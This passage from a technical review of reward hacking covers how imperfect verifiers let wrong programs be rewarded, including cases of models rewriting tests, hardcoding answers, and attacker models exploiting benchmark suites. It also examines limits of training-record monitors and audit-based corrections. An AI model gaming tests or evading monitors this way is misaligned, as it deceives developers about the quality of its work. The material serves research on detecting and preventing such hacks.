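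A widening gap between reward and correctness is much weaker evidence that training has departed from the base model. On the harder prompt, J_R − J_C grows from 1 percentage point to 91 while the hacked share stays the same. Pooling the two prompts is also misleading. The pooled share of accepted responses that are errors rises from 18% before training to about 50% afterwards because acceptance rises much more on the prompt with the higher share. Li and colleagues found that this effect alone would raise the pooled share by 5.7 percentage points in their experiment, so they computed the share for each prompt and averaged the results.

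### Resampling meets the same ceiling

A developer can also use a verifier without training, by sampling responses until one passes. That response is a random draw from the base model's accepted responses, so this method matches the policy in the table for β near 0. More attempts raise the chance that a response passes, but the accuracy of passing responses can't exceed 1 minus the hacked share.

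In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how much repeated sampling can improve accuracy when the tests accept some wrong programs. They used HumanEval's original tests as the verifier and the larger HumanEval+ suite as the standard of correctness, and drew at least 200 programs per task from each model. Among programs that passed the original tests, a larger share of those from weaker models were wrong, so some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

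They also included a penalty for wrong programs and found that the best number of attempts was often below 10, even when additional attempts carried no penalty. The two prompts in the table show why. It takes 10 attempts on average to get an accepted response to the easier prompt and 91 to the harder one. Suppose a correct response is worth +1, an accepted error −1, and no response 0. The average value per prompt is about +0.22 with a limit of 10 attempts and about −0.01 with no limit, because the extra attempts mostly add accepted errors on the harder prompt.

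### How gradient steps depart from the optimum

The inheritance result describes the best possible policy under a KL penalty. Actual training takes a limited number of gradient steps, often with little or no penalty. Li and colleagues show that such steps change the proportions even when there is only one prompt. If training can adjust each response's probability independently, two accepted responses with probabilities π₁ and π₂ change relative to each other at the rate

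d/dt log(π₁ / π₂) = (π₁ − π₂) × (1 − J_R)

The more common response gains on the other, because the model samples it more often and so reinforces it more often.

We can solve this for the two prompts above, assuming one response of each kind. By the time the verifier accepts 90% of responses, the hacked share has fallen from 10% to about 1.4% on the easier prompt and risen from 91% to about 99.6% on the harder one. Correctness on the harder prompt first rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%, then starts to fall once the accepted error makes up about half of all responses, and eventually drops below its starting level. So plain gradient training can reduce correctness on a prompt where the penalised optimum would raise it.

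Moya and colleagues give a general condition for this. Write q for the hacked share over all prompts, so that J_C = J_R × (1 − q). Correctness falls while reward rises when

J_R × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of J_R)

The left side is the correctness lost as errors make up more of the accepted responses, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance. For example, if J_R is 0.6 and q is 0.2, one more point of acceptance adds 0.8 points of correctness when q is held fixed. Correctness falls only if q rises by more than 1.33 points over the same period. Moya and colleagues prove that a run has a later checkpoint with higher reward and lower correctness than an earlier one exactly when this inequality holds at some moment in the run. Their proof assumes idealised training, in which the parameters continuously follow the exact gradient of J_R.

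They also work out what makes q grow. For each kind of response, let s be the direction in which to move the parameters to raise the log-probability of that kind fastest: s_G for correct responses, s_H for accepted errors and s_N for rejected responses. Then q grows when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|² > 0

Moya and colleagues call the term containing q the hack bias. Accepted errors contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so this term is never negative, and if the directions stay fixed, it grows as errors become more common.

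The other term, correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive when the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. Suppose a model's rejected programs are mostly long and unfinished, its correct programs are shorter, and lookup tables like Program B are shorter still. An update toward shorter programs favours correct programs over rejected ones, but it favours the lookup tables even more. Leakage can also be negative, and then it counteracts the hack bias.

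In the example with one prompt and three independently adjustable responses, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows only if it is already above one half. This is why the easier prompt improved and the harder one got worse. In a real model, this threshold depends on the parameters and can change during training, and calculating it requires knowing which accepted responses are wrong.

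### Errors that many prompts accept

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update on one prompt also changes its responses to others. Li and colleagues studied this with a model of about 100,000 parameters, small enough to compute the probability of every response exactly. The model multiplied pairs of digits from 2 to 9, which gives 64 prompts, and answered each with one of the 100 two-digit strings. For each prompt, the verifier accepted the right product and one wrong string. The researchers varied the number of prompts for which it accepted the same wrong string, from 1 to all 64, and kept the false-positive rate over the 99 wrong strings constant.

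Before reinforcement learning, the model answered correctly with probability 44.1%, and its average hacked share was 0.128. The researchers then trained it for 400 steps without a KL penalty, ten times in each condition. When the checker accepted a different wrong string for each prompt, the hacked share fell to 0.025 and accuracy rose to 97.4%. When it accepted the same wrong string for all 64 prompts, the hacked share rose to 0.160 and accuracy rose to 84.0%.

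A simple calculation suggests why. Training scores each response relative to the average reward, so a string scores 1 − J_R where it passes and −J_R where it fails. Suppose the model writes the string equally often on every prompt, and updates carry over equally between prompts. If a fraction u of the prompts accept the string, the combined push is

u × (1 − J_R) − (1 − u) × J_R = u − J_R

Training pushes up an error that passes on 60% of prompts when the acceptance rate is 50%, but pushes it down when the rate is 80%. In a real model, the fraction u has to be weighted by how often the model writes the error on each prompt and how strongly the updates carry over. Li and colleagues stress that even the weighted version covers only one of several effects and doesn't predict the final hacked share.

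As a control, they gave each prompt its own copy of the model, so that an update on one prompt could not affect another. The number of prompts for which the same string was accepted then made almost no difference. Even when it was accepted for all 64, the copies reached 95.9% accuracy and their hacked share fell by 0.090. The dependence on shared errors therefore comes from shared parameters.

The evidence that training amplifies shared errors is less steady than the two averages suggest. Among the ten runs with one string for all prompts, the final hacked share ranged from 0.02 to 0.56. The median was 0.11, which is below the starting level. The result also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step:

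- At three times the learning rate, the hacked share rose by 0.600 on average when all prompts accepted the same string, and it rose in all ten runs. It still fell by 0.098 when the strings were all different.
- At ten times the original rate, it rose in all ten runs even with different strings, and accuracy in that condition collapsed to 27.5%.

At every learning rate where training converged, the hacked share ended higher when more prompts accepted the same error. Whether it ended above its starting level depended on the learning rate. The pattern also appeared with GRPO, using groups of eight sampled responses. The hacked share fell by 0.103 when prompts accepted different strings and rose by 0.663 when they all accepted the same one.

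A KL penalty kept the rate of accepted errors closer to the base model's, which did not always help. When the strings differed for each prompt, a strong penalty (β = 0.3) kept the hacked share at its starting level and lowered final accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it prevented training from removing the errors.

Two repairs that remove the same number of verifier errors can lead to different accuracy. Li and colleagues built a verifier that accepted two wrong strings on each prompt, one common to all prompts and one specific to that prompt. They compared removing the common string with removing the 64 specific ones; each repair removed 64 accepted errors. At the higher learning rate, accuracy was 38 points higher after removing the common string (95% interval 22 to 55). At the original rate, it was 8 points higher. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 after either repair, so a developer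 watching the reward would not have noticed the difference.

### Evidence from language models

Zhang's comparison of original and extra tests on MBPP is the strongest evidence for inheritance. Zhang fixed the main analysis before collecting the data. Zhang also trained without a KL penalty, so the inheritance formula did not guarantee the result. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the base model and measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share predicted the same share during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across tasks. On training tasks where the initial sample contained accepted errors, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other training tasks.

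Training could often have amplified these errors. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, all the accepted programs failed the extra tests, so all of the positive reinforcement went to programs that failed. Yet their shares on individual tasks barely grew. Zhang also checked the study's three base models for 11 persistent kinds of accepted error. For 9 of the 11 kinds, the typical wrong output was at least as common among the base models' accepted errors as among the trained models'.

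The extra tests are imperfect. Zhang checked all 2,821 accepted programs that failed them and judged only 47.6% to be wrong. The others failed for reasons such as faulty tests or invalid inputs. Separate 800-step runs with two other small models showed no growth either, although for one of them the experiment would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

A rule-learning experiment in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) suggests the opposite. In each task, the model reads descriptions of several trains, some labeled eastbound, and has to give a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". One verifier checks only whether the rule gives the right labels, so it accepts a bare list of the eastbound trains. The other renames the trains and cars before checking, so a real rule still works but a list of the old names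 fails.

The researchers trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps with identical settings except for the verifier. The gap between the reward and the score on renamed tasks reached about 3.5 points out of 10 with the weaker verifier and stayed near zero with the renaming verifier.

This shows that the weaker verifier caused the listing, but not that training amplified it beyond what the inheritance formula allows. On hard tasks, the base model may have almost never found the rule but occasionally written a list. The hacked share on those tasks would then have been high from the start, and the gap would have grown as acceptance rose, as it did on the harder prompt in the table. The shares by task before and after training would distinguish the two explanations, but Helff and colleagues don't report them. They do report that longer training can make the shortcut appear. The released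 Olmo-3 32B model wrote no lists on 1,000 tasks, while Olmo-3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning, wrote 13.

*Countdown-Code* has clearer evidence of amplification. The model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It can edit both the file for its expression and the file containing the test, so it can pass by rewriting the test to always succeed. A separate program checks the expression against the original puzzle, so the researchers know the true reward exactly.

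Reinforcement learning alone taught only two of eight models to cheat. Models were then fine-tuned on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2% cheated. The fine-tuned models cheated in almost none of their attempts, but reinforcement learning raised the rate to a peak of between 80% and 90% for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. Some models abandoned correct solutions as cheating spread. The penalised optimum can't produce such a fall in correctness, so these runs did more than inherit their errors.

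The fine-tuning data still mattered. When the researchers removed every cheating solution before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning and the true reward reached about 0.78. The data also influenced how models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, trained on o4-mini's solutions, almost always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat without those solutions, changed the target number. In another experiment, which used sets of 2,000 examples, Qwen2.5-3B's cheating rate levelled off at about 19% when 5% of the examples cheated, and at a higher rate when 10% or 20% did. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, even after fine-tuning on the contaminated data. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same environment with 10% cheating demonstrations and also found that a model trained only on the test result quickly learned to cheat.

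### What would reconcile the results

Li and colleagues suggest that the studies differ in how many tasks the same error works on. Most of the bugs in Zhang's study are specific to a single task, while rewriting the test file works on every Countdown puzzle and listing the eastbound trains works on every task with the weaker verifier. This could explain why accepted errors spread in two of the studies but not in Zhang's.

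The explanation doesn't fit every result. In Li and colleagues' experiment, training at moderate learning rates suppressed errors that were accepted on only one prompt, but in Zhang's, such errors persisted at about the same level. A widely accepted error doesn't always spread either. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, responses containing "let me verify" passed on every problem, but the models stopped using the phrase. With reinforcement learning alone, six of the eight models in *Countdown-Code* did not learn to exploit a loophole that worked on every puzzle. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that a model's ability to trigger an error matters more than how often the verifier makes it. Their conclusion fits these cases but doesn't predict when an error will spread.

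A test of Li and colleagues' explanation would need to vary the number of tasks whose checkers accept the same error, while holding fixed the model, the false-positive rate and the base model's initial error frequency. It would also need to vary the learning rate and KL penalty separately, since both changed the outcome in the multiplication experiment. Countdown-style puzzles would suit this test because their true reward is quick to compute.

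Researchers would also need to measure the hacked share on each prompt before and after training. That takes many more samples than Zhang's 16 per task, which are enough to find common errors but not rare ones. If the base model writes an accepted error once in 1,000 attempts, 16 samples will miss it about 98% of the time. An error that training only made more common will then look like one that training created.

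## Can the training record reveal accepted errors?

To measure a hacked share, a developer has to know which accepted responses are wrong. In an ordinary training run, the developer has only the verifier's results and a record of everything the model did. Accepted errors might leave a trace in that record, such as a jump in reward or a change in style.

Moya and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to find accepted errors from the training record alone. In their definition, the record contains every prompt, response and verdict, as well as the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients at each step. It leaves out only information about correctness that doesn't come from the verifier.

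### One record, several definitions of correctness

Take the median task again, with tests on lists of odd length only. Suppose half of the model's programs average the two middle values of an even-length list. Another 20% are Program A, which returns the larger of the two, and the tests reject the remaining 30%. The first two kinds behave identically on odd-length lists, so the tests accept both. The person who set the task could have wanted any of three things:

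| Intended function | Correct programs | J_C | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything that works on odd-length lists | Both accepted kinds | 70% | 0% |
| Python's `median` | The averaging program | 50% | 29% |
| Python's `median_high` | Program A | 20% | 71% |

The tests are valid under all three intentions. If the model is trained once for each intention, with the same prompts, starting parameters and random numbers, it writes the same first response each time. The tests then return the same result, and the model gets the same update. Every later step repeats in the same way, so the three training records are identical.

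A monitor that reads only the training record must give the same output in all three cases. If it raises an alarm when the intended function was `median`, it also raises one when only odd lengths mattered and there was no error to find. If the training or the monitor involves random choices, the probability of an alarm is the same in all three cases, so the monitor's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

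A developer who already knows that some accepted programs are wrong can rule out the first row, but the other two rows give opposite labels to every accepted program. Any prediction about an accepted program is therefore right under one of these rows and wrong under the other. The monitor's error probabilities under the two rows add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Moya and colleagues build such a pair for any task where the model writes both correct responses and accepted errors, by swapping the labels of all the accepted responses.

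Instead of identifying the errors, a developer might only need to make them rarer without losing correct responses. Moya and colleagues call this selective control. The swapped labels show that the record can't guarantee this either, because a correction computed from it changes the model in the same way under both definitions. If the correction makes Program A rarer, it removes errors when the intended function was `median`, but correct programs when it was `median_high`.

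The same limit applies to the KL penalty and other regularisation that uses only the policy and the verifier. In a small simulation, Moya and colleagues penalised the size of the reward gradient and scored each run under two opposite definitions. With no penalty, training was selective under one definition throughout and never under the other. With the strongest penalty, it was selective under the second definition for less than a quarter of the time, and no longer under the first.

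### What the proofs leave open

The argument is simple because correctness could affect the record only through the verdicts. It depends on allowing every labelling of the accepted responses, however absurd. One such labelling counts Program B, the lookup table, as correct and every general program as wrong, which no real user would want.

The record contains the full text of Program B, and an engineer who reads it can see that it doesn't compute medians. The engineer has to make that judgment, because the verdicts don't connect the text to correctness. Reading the task helps in the same way, because "median" rarely means the high median. The model's stated reasoning can also help if the model writes that it is handling only the tested inputs. That reasoning may be part of the recorded response, but an engineer who treats it as evidence must also assume that it describes what the program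 does.

Moya and colleagues accept all of this and say that their results don't mean every monitor fails on every task. The theorem is therefore a poor argument against monitoring and is more useful as a check on a proposed monitor. The monitor's designer should be able to say where its information about correctness comes from. An alarm based on how fast the reward rises has no such source unless the designer has learned what that pattern means from earlier runs with known labels.

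### Correcting training with audits

Moya and colleagues get the missing information from audits. Each audit reveals the value of c for one accepted response, which rules out every definition that gives that response a different value. An audit that finds Program A wrong would eliminate the first and third rows of the table.

Moya and colleagues add a step to each update, which they call projected audit correction, to make audited errors less likely. They start with the step that lowers the probability of these errors fastest, but it can also make correct responses rarer because responses share parameters. They therefore remove the part of the step that lies along the reward gradient, the direction in which acceptance rises fastest. The remaining step has no immediate effect on acceptance, so any probability it takes from accepted errors must go to correct responses.

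In the median example, if training can adjust the three kinds of program independently, the correction without the projection moves about 82% of the probability it takes from Program A to the averaging program and 18% to rejected programs. With the projection, all of it goes to the averaging program.

Meanwhile, the verifier's reward may still be pushing the errors up. If h is the gradient of the probability of accepted errors, g is the reward gradient and h⊥ is what remains of h after the projection, accepted errors become rarer and correct responses more common when

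λ × |h⊥|² > h · g

The left side is how fast a correction of strength λ lowers the errors, and the right side is how fast ordinary training raises them. In the example, the two sides are 0.0385λ and 0.0072, so the errors fall if λ is above about 0.19. With a weaker correction, accepted errors become more common, but the hacked share can still fall if correct responses grow faster.

The theorem assumes exact gradients, correct audit labels and audits that cover every accepted error the model might write. The last assumption is very hard to meet, but partial coverage also works if reducing the audited errors reduces the others too. A developer can also audit each accepted response with a known probability and divide the result by that probability. This gives the right update direction on average, but if audits are rare, each one carries a large weight, which makes individual updates noisy.

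### How well the correction worked

Moya and colleagues first tried the correction in simulated one-step tasks, known as contextual bandits, with eight prompts and 48 possible responses to each. Training began with equal probability on correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. Ordinary training and the gradient penalty both increased the accepted errors. The unprojected correction at first reduced both these errors and correct responses, while the projected one reduced the errors and increased correct responses throughout. When the audits covered only a small fraction of the accepted errors, a neural-network policy still made many of them at the end of training.

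They then trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a table. The verifier checked only the last pair of the 12-digit answer. Each prompt included a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint produced an accepted error. Each run had 20 rounds of GRPO and 320 responses in total. The figures are averages over five runs on held-out prompts:

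| Method | Share of accepted responses audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | – | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Unprojected correction | 100% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Projected correction | 100% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Unprojected correction | 25% | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Projected correction | 25% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

The audits mattered, but the projection affected only the speed of learning, not the final result. Under full auditing, accuracy after five rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

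Full auditing is an unrealistic test, because if the verifier never rejects a correct response and someone audits every accepted one, the developer knows c for every response and could simply train on it. Moya and colleagues don't report a comparison with training on c directly. The runs with 25% auditing are more informative, because they needed only 72 audits on average instead of 293. But almost every error in this task comes from the same habit of copying the hint, so the developer can learn a lot about other prompts by auditing one. Bugs specific to one task would probably need many more audits.

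The correction was also strong, with each step at least as large as the ordinary update. By comparison, Egashira and colleagues' "python" runs failed despite occasional use of a perfect verifier. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but one difference is that an audit correction trains the model directly against the errors it finds.

### Cheaper sources of information

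The simplest alternative is to use tests that the model never trains on. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems and withheld 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. On the 145 problems with unambiguous tests, seven of Claude Code's solutions passed the visible tests by hardcoding answers or using a heuristic that didn't solve the general problem. The withheld tests caught four of the seven. Two honest attempts also failed the withheld tests, and the paper counts these as false alarms because its goal was to detect cheating. If the goal is to find accepted errors, flagging an honest program that misses an edge case is a correct detection.

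As the three heuristics that passed show, withheld tests drawn at random from the original suite tend to have the same gaps as the rest, so Program A would pass them too.

Helff and colleagues use knowledge of the task instead. A real rule about trains still works after someone renames the trains, but a list of eastbound trains doesn't, so a program can detect a list by checking a single answer against the original and renamed trains. This needs no access to the model's parameters or reasoning. On 1,000 tasks, it found 4 such lists from GPT-5, 83 from GPT-5 mini at its highest reasoning setting and 368 from GPT-5 nano. On the hardest quarter of the tasks, GPT-5 nano found a working rule only 3% of the time, and about 96% of the answers that the ordinary checker accepted were lists.

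The renaming check takes little compute, but it finds only errors that the change disrupts. Shuffling a list shouldn't change its median, and checking this catches Program B, whose table contains the original order, but not Program A. Reversing the sign of every number should reverse the sign of the median, and checking this on a list of even length catches Program A, which returns 5 for [1, 3, 5, 7] but −3 instead of −5 for [−1, −3, −5, −7]. But `median_high` also fails this check, so whoever chooses it has already decided that the intended function is `median`, which the verdicts didn't show.

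A second language model can review responses without a special check for each task. In *EvilGenie*, GPT-4.1 reviewed the final code alongside the problem and made no mistakes on the unambiguous problems. However, there were only 12 confirmed cases of cheating or heuristics, and people only spot-checked the solutions that no method had flagged.

Longer transcripts are harder to review. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested models as reviewers on 517 synthetic coding sessions, 249 of them clean. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on single sessions and 63% when it could compare several. The second figure is a macro F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and averages over hacked and clean sessions, although the paper describes it as the share of hacks detected. Models were better at spotting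 mechanical changes to tests than at spotting hacks that depended on the purpose of the task. Three of the best reviewers agreed about 91% of the time, so adding more models may not catch many more errors.

Newer results are better. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined several datasets into 5,021 test items. Of the models that covered every item, the two best each classified over 93% correctly. The four best were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two sets of tool-use sessions than on the other items. One of those two sets came from Deshpande and colleagues.

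Hacks are far more common in these benchmarks than they would be in many training runs. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one of the two best models, wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean items. If 1% of accepted responses were hacks and it caught them all, more than two thirds of the responses it flagged would still be clean. The benchmark labels also record whether a response is a hack, not whether it is correct, so high accuracy on them doesn't show that a reviewer would notice an ordinary bug like Program A's.

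A developer can also look for errors before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes probing the verifier for defects, such as running only the visible tests. Moya and colleagues' proof covers extra queries to the verifier, so more verdicts alone would not help. A probe reveals an error when the verifier accepts an answer that the probe's author already knows is wrong.

| Source | Information beyond the verdict | Main cost | What it can miss |
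|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | c for one response | Expert time or an exact checker | Responses nobody audits |
| Withheld tests | Behaviour on more inputs | Fewer tests for training, or new ones to write | Gaps shared with the visible tests |
| Altered task | A change that correct answers must survive | Finding a suitable change | Errors that survive it too |
| Second model's review | The reviewer's knowledge of tasks and code | A model call per response | Ordinary bugs, and hacks in long sessions |
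| Probing the verifier | Probes known to be wrong | Writing the probes | Defects that no probe reaches |

Gabor and colleagues suggest using withheld tests as a quick first filter, so that a model needs to review fewer responses. The same approach could direct laborious audits to suspicious responses, but auditing only those would miss the errors that no filter catches. With Moya and colleagues' weighting, a developer can audit suspicious responses more often, as long as every accepted response keeps some known chance of an audit.

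## How often do real test suites accept wrong programs, and can they be repaired?

Researchers have used audits, extra tests and model reviewers to check published test suites. Their figures for how often these suites accept wrong programs run from under 1% to more than half, partly because they measure three different things:

- the share of tasks for which someone can find a wrong program that passes
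- the share of rewarded responses in a training set that are wrong
- the share of passing submissions to a benchmark that are wrong

We call a task exploitable if an attacker has found a wrong program that passes its tests. (We avoid "hackable" because Skalse and colleagues already use it for a concept that concerns policies.) One such program is enough, even if no model would write it without being told to cheat. The other two shares measure how many accepted programs are wrong, so they are hacked shares.

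On a single benchmark, the share of tasks that can be exploited can differ greatly from the share of passing submissions that are wrong. DeepSWE consists of software tasks that engineers wrote from scratch, with hand-written tests. Rajan found that an attacker model could exploit 9 of 112 DeepSWE tasks (8.0%), but judged only 12 of 1,344 passing submissions (0.9%) to be wrong.

### Tasks that an attacker can exploit

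Rajan's main audit used Claude Sonnet 4 to attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, the model was given the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, labelled as the fix it must not write. It then proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran the 127 patches to which the model assigned the highest confidence, and 25 of them, across 14 tasks, passed.

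A patch that passes may be correct, so Rajan compared the text of each patch with the reference fix, then ran both on 6 to 12 inputs chosen by another model. On three of the 14 tasks, the attacker had passed only by writing the reference fix, which left 11 exploitable tasks, or 22.4%. The first version of the paper, in June 2026, did not include this check and reported 28.6%. One of the remaining patches, for the astronomy library Astropy, checked which functions had called it and changed its behaviour only inside two named tests.

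A newer attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, exploited 28, 29 and 28 of the 49 tasks in three runs, and 35 tasks in at least one of them. Its success rate fell sharply when Rajan withheld the excerpt from the reference patch:

| Attacker | Passing patch differs from the reference on some input | Differs on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
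| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no excerpt | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Both columns give shares of the 49 tasks. The right-hand column is stricter because two correct fixes can behave differently on inputs the issue never mentions. A person read Sonnet 4's passing patches and found clear hacks on 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%), but nobody read Sonnet 5.5's. A model in training wouldn't see the reference patch, so 57.8% probably overstates what it could find in a few attempts.

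The sample is also small. It contains the first tasks in the dataset's order, which come from only 2 of its 12 projects. Even if Rajan had drawn the tasks at random, a result of 11 out of 49 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 36%.

The results of larger audits also depend on method. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three strong models to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks without letting them see the tests, and found 323 tasks exploitable (16%). In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report 409 of 1,860 (22%). For the widely used Terminal-Bench 2.0, the first paper reports 13 of 89 tasks as exploitable and the second reports 47. Both papers describe the same three attackers and the same number of successful attacks, 3,632,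 so the difference presumably comes from how they counted tasks that appear in several benchmarks.

Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench, models passed the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had exploited in its first run 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. But most of this gap arises because Sonnet 5.5, like the other models, fails on tasks that are hard to pass by any means. When Rajan compared exploitable tasks only with random sets of tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could pass, the first run's result was no longer distinguishable from chance. Pooling all three runs left a modest effect (p = 0.014).

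### Wrong programs among rewarded responses

To find out what tests have rewarded in practice, Rajan examined the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Its developers fine-tuned it on 5,016 recorded agent sessions, chosen because their final patches passed the tests. Although this isn't reinforcement learning, the tests played the same part in selecting what the model learned from.

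Rajan ran 873 of these patches, at most one per task, alongside the reference fix. Of these, 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on a case that the issue described. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 169 and judged 60 wrong (6.9% of the 873), 91 harmless and 18 unclear.

Many of the harmless differences concerned ordering or formatting. In 15 cases, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did, so counting every difference as an error would have marked the better patch wrong. Some of the wrong fixes were ordinary oversights, such as a registry that loaded only 400 of its 589 entries. Others were deliberate special cases, including one that detected the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a table.

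A second model reviewed the same cases without seeing the first verdicts. It agreed that 56 of the 60 were wrong and marked 32 more as wrong, so the rate is 6.4% if both reviewers must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. The reviewers, the attackers and the models that chose the inputs were all Claude models, and no person labelled any of these cases. Errors that Claude models tend to miss would therefore be absent from every count. Rajan also left out patches identical to the reference, about 7% of those extracted, so the share of wrong patches among all rewarded patches would be slightly lower.

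Two other training sets had lower rates. Rajan judged 5.4% of 485 patches wrong in data from R2E-Gym, another collection of software tasks, and 2.3% of 384 wrong in Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces. The second figure comes from a stricter review, and counting every patch that only one reviewer called wrong would raise it to 4.4%.

In all three sets, the hacked share is probably well below the share of exploitable tasks. But these solutions were collected only once, and a model that trains against the same tests for many steps could start writing more of the errors, as some models did in *Countdown-Code*.

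### Wrong programs among benchmark passes

Liu and colleagues made an early measurement of this kind in 2023 with HumanEval+, using a language model to write inputs for the extra tests and a program to alter them. According to *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026), the larger suite lowered pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes, by up to 19.3–28.9% across 26 models. Most of the added tests were redundant, since Liu and colleagues could shrink the suite by a factor of 47 and keep similar effectiveness. At least one was faulty, and *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* had to drop a task from one experiment because that test couldn't handle the correct type of answer.

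HumanEval+ is now easy for strong models. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), five recent models failed only 3–12% of a sample of 24 tasks on their first attempt. Current benchmarks mostly ask for changes to whole projects, where bugs can depend on how a particular patch works, so a suite written in advance may miss them no matter how many tests it has.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, therefore write new tests for each submission after it has passed. An agent running GPT-5.5 lists the requirements in the task description, looks for ones that the patch may violate, and writes tests for them. To count against the patch, a test has to meet three conditions:

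1. It checks something that the task description requires.
2. The reference solution passes it.
3. The submitted patch fails it.

Each condition guards against a different mistake. Tests written from the description alone may specify the wrong result, and running them on the reference can reveal this. Tests written only to separate the patch from the reference may reject a patch for a harmless choice, such as the wording of an error message. A second agent therefore reviews each test against the description, without using the reference to infer what the task requires.

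One DeepSWE task called for compressed snapshots, but its tests checked only that one compressed file was smaller than another. A submitted patch made the file smaller by cutting bytes off the end, which left it unreadable. The patch passed the original tests but would fail one that decompressed the file.

Yao and colleagues applied this method to 4,487 passing submissions and rejected 1,545 of them, or 34.4%:

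| Benchmark | Passing submissions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |

The overall figure mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied 63% of the submissions. Without it, the rate is 18.6%. On SWE-bench Verified, only 7.6% of passing submissions failed the new tests, although Rajan's stronger attacker could exploit more than half of the tasks sampled from that benchmark.

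### Why two audits of DeepSWE disagree

Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE submissions, while Rajan judged 0.9% wrong. The two audits examined different submissions, and Rajan skipped tasks whose faults were already fixed. But the steps of Rajan's review suggest that the rule for confirming an error accounts for much of the gap:

| Rajan's requirement | Patches that meet it | Share of 1,344 |
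|---|---|---|
| Differs from the reference on something the task states | 542 | 40.3% |
| Two model reviewers also call the patch wrong | 47 | 3.5% |
| A stricter model review agrees | 12 | 0.9% |

Rajan's rate was close to that of Yao and colleagues before any reviewer looked at the differences. Rajan's reviewers judge the patch itself and can excuse a difference as harmless. Yao and colleagues use a reviewer to judge whether the new test is fair, and they reject a patch that fails even one fair test.

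The stricter rule misses some errors. The last review was inconclusive for 15 of the 47 patches, and counting them all as wrong would raise the rate to 2.0%. Rajan also wrote tests for the eight affected tasks and ran them on every passing leaderboard patch for those tasks. The tests rejected 31 of 437 patches, including 19 that no reviewer had seen. But a task description can imply far more than its author meant to require, so a patch can fail a test that looks fair and still be what the user wanted. Neither audit can establish where the true rate lies between 0.9% and 43.5%, because models made the final decision in both.

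The rejection rate depends heavily on the audit procedure. Yao and colleagues also developed a reduced audit, which examines a few submissions per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. On DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon together, it rejected 63.6% of passing submissions, compared with 43.2% for the full audit. The full audit agreed with only about half of the reduced audit's rejections. Yao and colleagues mainly blame unclear task descriptions, because a test based on one reading of an ambiguous requirement now counts against every submission based on another. An earlier method, SWE-ABS, strengthens each suite before any submissions are tested, and it rejected only 8.5% of the same passing submissions.

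### Can a model write the missing test?

Once an audit has found a wrong program that the test suite accepts, a useful new test must accept the reference solution and reject that program. Running the test on both programs is an easy way to check this, but a model asked to judge the test by reading it is often wrong.

Rajan tried to repair eight exploitable SWE-bench Verified tasks with tests written by Claude Sonnet 4, but 61.9% of the tests failed on the reference patch. One test required a Django function to decode special characters, though the function is meant to encode them. In a run that didn't check the tests against the reference patch, a model judge reported that seven of the eight tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

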